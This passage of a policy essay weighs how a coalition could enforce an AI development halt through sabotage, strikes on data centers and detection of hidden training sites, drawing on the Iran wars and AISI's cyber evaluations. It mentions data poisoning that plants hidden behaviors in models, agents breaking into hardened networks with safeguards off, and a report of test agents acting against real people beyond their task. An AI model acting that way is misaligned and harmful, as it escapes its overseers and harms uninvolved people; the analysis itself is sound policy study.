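When Stuxnet broke a centrifuge, Iran had to replace the machine. Crashing a training run does much less damage because, as Abecassis pointed out in his critique of MAIM, developers can return to a saved copy. They lose only the work done since that copy, plus the time it takes to find the fault. If they save a copy every six hours, a crash might set them back a day. If a saboteur quietly interfered for 20 days, developers might have to go back 20 days and work out which copies they could still trust. As at Natanz, hidden damage helps the attacker more than a sudden breakdown, though AI developers would probably notice it sooner than Iran's operators did.

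Copying matters even more after training ends. Iran had to make every kilogram of enriched uranium, but a finished model with a trillion parameters fits on a few hard drives, and its developers can keep a copy in another city. Wrecking the data center would then only limit how many copies of the model the holdout could run. Sabotage has to succeed before training ends to prevent the model from existing. Barnett and Scher add that while large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, a holdout might need only a little further training on an existing model. Other states might then have no warning and very little to attack.

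Damage to power or cooling would last longer than a crash, but an ordinary blackout might do less harm to a data center than to a centrifuge plant. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes a later blackout at Natanz. Centrifuges have to slow down gradually and may shake themselves apart if the power fails suddenly. Chips mostly survive a power cut, and engineers can usually restore electricity quickly, so an attacker who wanted a long shutdown would have to ruin the equipment that supplies the site. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, and few places have hundreds of megawatts to spare. An Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. But an attack on that scale would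 be difficult to pass off as an accident and could black out homes and hospitals that share the grid.

Corrupting the training data comes closest to Stuxnet, since it might go unnoticed for a long time. Help Net Security describes research in which the number of corrupted samples needed stayed nearly constant however large the training set was, so this kind of sabotage would take little effort. The researchers planted narrow hidden behaviors in models, though, which is easier than making a model worse at everything without its developers noticing.

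A more serious drawback of using sabotage to enforce a halt is that tampering with an AI system without stopping it could increase the risk of losing control, which the coalition fears. Damaging a centrifuge reduces the uranium it can enrich, but corrupting a model's training data may leave the model just as capable and make its behavior less predictable.

### Which losses would hurt most

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a general model of how one country could degrade another's AI capacity. Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In the model, a country needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and some of these take longer to increase than others. A country with plenty of chips gains nothing from buying more if it can't power or cool them.

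For a saboteur, this means the target's scarcest resource matters most. Suppose a holdout owns 20,000 chips but has electricity for only 15,000. Destroying 4,000 chips would not reduce its computing power at first, since the remaining 16,000 would still be more than it could run. Cutting its electricity by a fifth would shut down 3,000 working chips, though how long the effect lasted would depend on how quickly the holdout could restore power.

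Chips might be the hardest thing to replace under an embargo. Iran's limited supply of materials made each broken centrifuge a more serious loss, and a holdout that could no longer buy chips would be in a similar position. Sabotage and export controls therefore work better together than separately, provided the saboteur destroys the chips.

The model has no numerical simulation, so it can't estimate how many months of delay an attack would cause. Clancy and Naugle also leave out data poisoning, tampering with chip supplies and improvements in training methods. The last omission matters because better training methods could make up for lost chips, as they could under an embargo. The model is also symmetrical, in that each country can attack the other's resources. If people went on using existing AI during a halt, the coalition's members would have many more data centers to protect than a small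 holdout would.

### Whether AI is making sabotage cheaper

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, tests how well AI can carry out cyberattacks by itself on simulated networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small company's network, which would take people an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, with nobody defending the network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It failed a test on industrial equipment, also without defenders, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed that test in 3 of 10 attempts by May.

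AISI then built a much better protected network, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

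Comparing $168 with the $300 million for covert projects against Iran would be misleading, because the models took over a simulated research network and did not have to damage anything physical. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping attackers, there was no human security team to evade, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). AISI nonetheless considers its figures "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

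AI is therefore greatly reducing the skilled work needed to break into networks. It has done less to replace the spies who learn how a particular plant operates. That knowledge may be easier to get for a data center than it was for Natanz, since an attacker can buy the same chips and study them. But a holdout that expected an attack could change its equipment and keep people away from it.

The states that already have the best hackers will probably benefit first. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that a few firms in two countries make the most capable models, and that in June 2026 the United States told a leading developer to apply for licenses before releasing its most advanced models to any foreigner. This fits Lindsay's view that cyberattacks mainly help the strong against the weak. If both countries belonged to the coalition, a holdout would at first have to defend itself with weaker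 AI.

That advantage may not last. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027, though AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the latest jumps. Weaker states and criminals could then attempt attacks that once needed a large intelligence agency. Defenders could use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, so it isn't clear which side would gain more.

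Attackers may also find AI agents harder to control than Stuxnet. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A coalition that used such agents against a holdout might unintentionally cause damage in countries it had no dispute with.

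During a halt, the coalition would keep its existing AI but stop developing more capable systems, while the holdout carried on. The holdout's models might eventually become better at defending its data centers than the coalition's were at attacking them. In that case, sabotage would be most likely to work early in the halt, when the evidence against the holdout was probably weakest.

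## The Iran strikes of 2025 and 2026, and the data centers hit in return

In June 2025, about 15 years after Stuxnet broke centrifuges at Natanz, Israel and the United States openly bombed the plant. They went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and there is still no settlement. On the second day of that war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf. The two wars offer recent evidence about how well bombing stops a program that is spread out and partly underground, and about how attacks affect data centers.

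### The strikes of June 2025

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors, and accepted close inspection. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later and had stopped honoring any of them by February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By June 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60%, which no other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had done. Weapons normally need uranium enriched to about 90%.

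On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he was removing a threat to Israel's survival and that Iran could build a bomb very soon. Trump joined the attack on 22 June and said his objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. But in March US intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. If they were right, the strikes were preventive, since Iran was acquiring an ability it might use later.

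Israel bombed Natanz and Isfahan and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. American B-2 bombers then dropped 14 of the world's largest bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. The fighting stopped on 24 June. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

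### How much the bombs destroyed

On the night of the American attack, Trump announced that it had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. Within days, the press obtained a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. The director of the CIA responded that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. On 2 July 2025 the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years, while Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again with some centrifuges within months.

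These estimates conflict partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding three large plants takes years, but a state with spare centrifuges, hidden uranium and experienced engineers could start again on a small scale much sooner.

No inspector has seen the damage, so the IAEA relies on satellite images. In its September 2025 report, the IAEA said the attacks destroyed the above-ground part of Natanz's pilot plant and extensively damaged the underground halls, and that it expected very significant damage at Fordow. Iran's three enrichment plants had held over 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades. Bombs also hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan where Iran made centrifuges or their parts. By November 2025, the attacks were assessed to have completely destroyed one of the three plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium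 stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*.

So far, the longer estimates for the plants themselves have held up better. On 28 October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025 (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). That sixteen-month stoppage is much longer than the one Stuxnet caused, but it is a poor measure of how long rebuilding would take, because Iran had little reason to rebuild at sites its enemies were watching and could bomb again.

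The stoppage matters because Iran had been producing quickly. In the four weeks before the first attack, it added 32.3 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or about 1.2 kg a day. At that rate it would have made another 600 kg by the end of October 2026, enough for around 14 more weapons if enriched further. But Iran already had enough for ten weapons before the attack, and the bombs may not have destroyed much of that material.

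### The missing uranium

Just before the attack, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. On 13 June 2025, as the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. Iran has never said what happened to the uranium.

Much of Iran's highly enriched uranium may have survived in tunnels at Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, reportedly told senators that the United States had not used bunker-busting bombs there because the tunnels were too deep. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution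 reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported in September 2026 that the agency has said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for four weapons.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. With typical assumptions about waste, producing a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 separative work units starting from natural uranium, but about 2.2 starting from 60% uranium. Iran's 60% stock had therefore already been through roughly 99% of the work needed to reach 90%. Enough of it for one weapon, about 44 kg, would need about 56 more units. A single cascade of 160 of Iran's better centrifuges, each doing perhaps 5 units a year, could finish in under a month. Iran would then have to turn the uranium into metal and build a weapon around it, which would take longer. The June strikes damaged the part of the Isfahan conversion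 plant that made the metal.

So a successful attack on 124 of Iran's 125 cascades would still have left the country able to make bomb material. Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it has in storage, because inspectors lost access to the workshops in February 2021.

### Why the inspectors have not returned

The IAEA's inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June 2025, three days before Israel attacked. The agency withdrew them from Iran later that month for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted a new resolution demanding information about the uranium.

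On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attack began that day and prevented the visit. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

Iran says normal inspections are impossible while it is under threat of attack. On 15 November 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over, and suggested that the IAEA probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked. That argument is self-serving, but the Pentagon would in fact learn from an inspector's report on Fordow whether to bomb it again. At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain,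 France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They said no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. During the previous quarter the agency had inspected only the Bushehr power station, which the attacks had not damaged.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" (AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)).

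### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Trump announced "major combat operations", and the opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

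In mid-November Secretary of State Marco Rubio defined victory as ensuring that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon, one way or the other", even if that meant depriving it of money or equipment. That goal is far more ambitious than destroying three plants, and it has no obvious end point. The United States had already hit the enrichment plants in 2025, and most of the damage the IAEA recorded at nuclear sites in spring 2026 was elsewhere. Attacks severely damaged a heavy water plant at Khondab and wrecked a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor. The agency also saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz.

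The heaviest fighting ended with a ceasefire in April. In June the two presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. It gave them 60 days to negotiate a broader settlement, according to NDTV's *"Going To Happen": UN Watchdog Chief On Inspection Of Iran's Nuclear Sites*. Iran also pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. But on 23 June its foreign ministry denied that inspectors were scheduled to visit the bombed sites, and three days later Grossi said the pledge would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026)).

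The memorandum soon collapsed, mainly over the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. American attacks resumed in July. By late August, Trump preferred economic pressure to reviving the deal, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

There was still no settlement on 4 December 2026. The United States was blockading Iran's ports and had turned away 163 ships. Iran said the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. The shipping analysts Kpler had counted attacks on at least 19 vessels in or near it between 1 and 27 November. Oil cost well over 30% more than before the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. American commanders said in November that the blockade had blocked over $30 billion worth of Iranian crude exports. Trump said it would "make sense"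 for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

Few governments preparing to raid a nuclear plant would plan for a nine-month war and a closed strait. The June 2025 strikes at first seemed to have few consequences for the attackers because Iran responded with restraint. But the strikes left the uranium unaccounted for, and the attackers struck again eight months later.

### Whether Iran now has more reason to build a bomb

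Before June 2025 Iran had a large enrichment program and, by the American assessment, no active effort to build a weapon. The attacks made that halfway position harder to defend inside Iran. Iran's enemies had bombed plants that inspectors were visiting, and attacked a second time two days after a round of talks. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built weapons, and has not been attacked. Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, is now dead, though outsiders disputed how binding the ruling was. An Iran International headline says that leaving the treaty has "returned to Iran debate".

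Iran also has reasons not to build a bomb. The attackers knew where to find its leaders and scientists, so Iran must expect them to discover a secret bomb project and strike before it was finished. The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, admitted that recent events had exposed large gaps in the intelligence services, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan on 29 November 2026. He also claimed that Iran had achieved deterrence in conventional war. That claim is partly bravado, but Iran's hold over the strait does let it apply pressure without a nuclear weapon.

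No public evidence shows that Iran has decided to build a nuclear weapon. Both Iran and the IAEA said in June 2026 that Iran was not enriching uranium, although the agency wrote in its formal report that month that it could not verify this. Force probably increased Iran's wish for a bomb and reduced its capacity to make many. It also removed the inspectors who could have told other countries which effect mattered more. Reiter describes a similar outcome in Iraq after the raid on Osirak, except that Iraq continued to receive inspectors at the ruins.

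A coalition enforcing a halt on AI could lose its inspectors in the same way. If it bombed a declared data center in a member state caught cheating, it might destroy the illegal cluster but then lose track of every other chip in the country. It would have less to lose by striking a state that had never admitted inspectors.

### Drones against Amazon

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

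The explosions damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire-suppression systems then soaked some of the equipment. Several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem had disruptions. In AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame points out that such sites are massive and hard to hide. Their fences, cameras and guards are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop missiles.

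AWS divides each region into at least three zones, with separate power and buildings some distance apart, so that customers can keep running if one fails. This works well against accidents. If each of three zones were independently down 0.1% of the time, at least two would be down at once about 0.0003% of the time. But a military attacker chooses which zones fail, and Iran knocked out two of the Emirati region's three zones in one day.

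Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran computing for the American military there. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said that classified American work stays in data centers in the United States, though some contractors' data might have been affected. It is also unclear whether the drone reached its target. AWS said the drone came down near the building, while Help Net Security reported that the damage came from debris of a drone that was shot down.

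### Still offline in September

AWS reported progress on repairs in the Emirates within two days, but the damage lasted for months. In April a second Bahraini zone failed and the whole region became unavailable. In mid-September AWS said it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the Emirati zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones, according to its statement in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

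| AWS site | After 1 March 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emirates, zone 1 | Running | Affected, recovery under way |
| Emirates, zone 2 | Offline | AWS cannot restore access |
| Emirates, zone 3 | Offline | Affected, recovery under way |
| Bahrain | One zone offline | Region unavailable, AWS cannot restore access |

AWS gave no date for restoring service in either country and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

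On 21 July Iranian state-linked media announced another attack, with the Revolutionary Guards claiming that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data center in Bahrain. No independent evidence supported the claim at the time, and neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials confirmed it, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for months, so the outage is not evidence for or against the claim. Some later reports treat the strike as fact.

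In April Iran also named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets. Days later it threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and others, but by June it had not carried out the threat. An attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars by common estimates, and Stargate UAE costs about $30 billion, so Iran could afford to lose hundreds of drones to air defenses to land one hit.

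The threat of attack alone may have disrupted some data center plans. In September the Emirates were revising their plans for a major AI data center project and considering dispersing the facilities, putting them underground or making them blast-resistant. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its share of the Abu Dhabi complex more than a year after announcing it, though companies delay such deals for many reasons.

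### How far the Amazon case applies to a holdout

The attacks leave little doubt that a large commercial data center is easy to hit. Iran did it with drones while the United States and Israel were bombing the country, and a coalition with stealth aircraft and cruise missiles would find it easier. A few hits put much of a region's computing out of service for over six months.

The length of the outage is weaker evidence than it looks, because AWS had to plan its repairs during a war in which Iran was threatening its buildings, and it could move customers to other countries while it waited. A government that considered its AI project vital would repair the site much faster if it had spare equipment. AWS also has not said how many chips it lost. Water and broken power lines can stop a data center whose most expensive parts still work, and a holdout might salvage those parts and install them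 elsewhere.

Most AWS customers resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that they could still reach. Software and data survived because copies existed elsewhere, and a finished AI model would survive the same way. The attacks took away local computing capacity. AWS has 39 regions to fall back on, whereas a holdout under a chip embargo might have only one or two sites and nobody willing to rent it more. Losing a data center would therefore hurt the holdout much more than it hurt Amazon.

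Other differences make the holdout's site a harder target. Amazon's data centers were ordinary commercial buildings at known addresses, built in peacetime without their own protection against air attack. Iran was already openly at war and did not need to prove that the buildings were doing anything forbidden. A government that expected a strike could surround its training site with air defenses, bury it, or keep its location secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the heat from a large data center makes burial difficult. The Emirates may soon find out how difficult it is, and a holdout could learn from their experience.

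Iran's choice of targets is also a warning to the coalition. The United States and Israel attacked Iran over uranium, and it responded by attacking cloud data centers, oil tankers and Gulf states that hosted American bases. In July it described its claimed strike on Amazon as retaliation for an American attack on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. A holdout that lost its data center could likewise retaliate against whatever its attackers and their allies had left exposed, including the coalition's many ordinary data centers, most of which are probably no better protected than Amazon's were.

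## Finding a hidden training site

A coalition enforcing a halt might have to find a site that a government was hiding, and then establish that the site was training a forbidden model. Iran did not have to search for Amazon's data centers, because their addresses were known. How hard both tasks are for a coalition depends mostly on how many chips the training needs.

### The size of the target

Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, a training run gets 40% of that, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, counting its cooling and other equipment. That power figure lies between the 1.3 kilowatts in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and the 1.5 in Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser's *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs

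0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the scale of the largest known runs of 2025, would therefore need about 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts for 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, would need about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts for the same period.

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 megawatts. The larger run would need about a fifth of that, as much power as a small city uses. The smaller run would need no more than a large commercial building uses.

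Sixteen chips, the most the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored sites, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume each chip actually achieves 10¹⁵ operations a second, two and a half times the speed assumed here.

### What each source of evidence can miss

An appendix to the MIRI draft rates how useful each source would be to foreign verifiers looking for clusters of different sizes. The table below gives some of those ratings, where "strong" means very useful and "weak" means useful but unreliable. The last column lists ways to evade each source, taken from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

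| Evidence | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | Ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Shell companies, older or home-made chips |
| Satellite and aerial images | Strong | Weak | None | Build underground, pump heat into water |
| Electricity use | Strong | None | None | Mask the use, build inside a power plant |
| Whistleblowers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Secrecy, a small team |
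| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Hide hardware, falsify logs |

Sales records are useful for tracking AI chips because so few companies make them, but they show who bought a chip more often than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. They think roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work, about seven times as many as the larger training run needs.

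Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000, or 3% of the world's stock. If a government could gather the chips in one place, even the low estimate would be enough for the larger run twice over.

*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a more hopeful estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together find 98.5% of existing chips. But if 660,000 chips are 3% of the stock, the missing 1.5% would be about 330,000, which is still enough for a large secret training run.

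Analysts identify large data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit into about 2,000 square meters but would need cooling towers that normally stand beside much larger buildings. The coolers for 1,000 chips look like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that, in its sample, recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Ten megawatts would run about 7,000 chips at the power per chip assumed here. This is a single test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

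The satellite company SatVu says that one of its thermal images shows which parts of an American data center are running and which are idle. Such an image could show that a supposedly empty hall was in use, but not whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI also has sources that a coalition might lack. According to its *Methodology*, it starts from news reports and previous research as well as images, and uses permits and company statements to estimate a site's size. A secret site would produce much less of this paperwork.

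The power supply of a 200-megawatt site is hard to hide because it requires heavy transmission lines or a dedicated power plant. Scher and colleagues note that satellites can see such lines and that burying them would take long, visible work. They suggest sending inspectors to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, whose normal power use could conceal a data center. A government could also generate the power on site. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

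Intercepted communications might help, but a training site doesn't need to communicate much. Its operators could bring in the training data on hard drives and keep the building off the internet. Interception is probably more useful against suppliers and engineers, who have to arrange deliveries and repairs. Intercepts can also mislead, as they did in the false report about a Chinese ship, which was partly based on them.

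Insiders can reveal what the chips are doing, which no outside sensor can. A large site needs researchers, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, and some of them may share the coalition's fear of superintelligence. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Wasil and colleagues also suggest paying them, as the United States does for reports of securities fraud, which can earn informants 10 to 30% of the penalties. They would have inspectors interview employees regularly, because a government might stop its workers from contacting anyone. Neither measure would help much in a country like North Korea, where people can rarely leave and inspectors can't ask questions. Insiders can also lie, as an Iraqi defector known as Curveball did when he invented mobile biological weapons laboratories that American officials cited before the 2003 war.

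Inspections are the best way to confirm what a suspected site is, since anyone who walks into a large data center would recognize it. But inspectors need an address and permission to enter. Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a hidden site with strong security would be hard to detect through inspections and aerial images. If the holdout never joined the halt, the coalition would have to rely on the other sources.

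### Hiding a site on purpose

The tests of satellite images used data centers that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000.

Wasil and colleagues consider heat hard to mask, but they list pumping it into a large body of water as a way to evade thermal imaging. Teague and colleagues examined an extreme version, a data center of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They estimate that a current of 0.17 meters a second would be enough to keep 200 megawatts of waste heat from warming the surface by more than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. The electrical equipment would hum, but a sensor would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to detect it, and ships and wind farms make noise at the same frequencies.

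Repairs would be much harder to hide. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 145,000 would have one about every 20 minutes. Many repairs require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable, so an underwater site would need many spares or regular visits by ships. Construction would also attract attention, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables required.

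Teague and colleagues therefore expect a cheat to choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Trucks can deliver chips to a factory without anyone noticing, and technicians can come and go. A government could also split the training among many buildings. Baker and colleagues say developers are getting better at this. The larger run would fit into 145 sites with 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts each, and each site would be too small for satellites to identify reliably. Splitting the training would slow it, since the sites would have to exchange data over long distances, and having workers at 145 sites would make a leak more likely.

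### How better methods shrink the target

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, reaching that capability would take one twenty-seventh as much computing after three years. A run that needs 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts today would then need about 5,400 chips and 7.5 megawatts, a smaller site than the satellites in Clymer's test could reliably detect. Sixteen chips could reach the capability of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in 67 days instead of five years.

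That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because people can already download models trained on more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Shrinking the larger run matters more, because a site that would have used as much electricity as a power station's biggest customer could instead look like a warehouse.

The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues used in 2025 is very uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. After three years of progress, sixteen chips would need 12 days at the fast end of that range and ten months at the slow end. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the gains since 2012 appear only in large training runs. At small scale, the researchers could account for less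 than a hundredfold improvement over 11 years. At that pace, the sixteen chips would need at least 17 months. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in 2026, say the pace will determine how long current enforcement measures remain viable, but they give no figure.

Better chips would also reduce the power needed. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. If training methods also became three times more efficient each year, a run that needs 200 megawatts today would need less than 2 megawatts in three years. A chip embargo should deny a holdout the better chips, and a ban on research could slow the improvement in methods. A coalition could also lower the legal limit on training as methods improved, but this would not make small sites any easier to detect.

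### How long past secret programs stayed secret

Governments have long relied on satellites to check arms agreements. The first American-Soviet nuclear treaties were verified only with each side's own satellites, radar and other monitoring technology, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). But those treaties limited missile launchers and submarines, which are easier to recognize from above than work inside a building. Secret weapons programs have usually been discovered in other ways.

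| Program or site | Work began | Public exposure | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons network | Early 1970s | After 1989 | A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspectors after the Gulf War |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An exile group |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | 2007–2008 | Photographs from inside |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | Western governments |
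| Centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | 2009 | 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |

Intelligence agencies knew about some of these sites before the public did. Western agencies had watched Fordow for some time and exposed it before it began enriching uranium. American analysts had seen the building at al-Kibar from above but couldn't tell what it was, because the Syrians had disguised its shape. The Yongbyon hall most resembles a hidden data center, because North Korea installed about 2,000 centrifuges inside an existing building within roughly 18 months of expelling the inspectors.

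These cases suggest that a coalition might find a hidden site in one to ten years, while a training run could take 100 days. The coalition would have more than 100 days, because the holdout must first gather chips, fit out a building and connect the power. But these cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because they leave out any program that nobody has found.

### Missed sites and false alarms

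A coalition that waits for strong evidence before attacking will miss some real training sites, but acting on weak evidence will lead it to attack buildings that aren't training sites. The choice is harder because many other facilities look similar. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw large, steady amounts of power.

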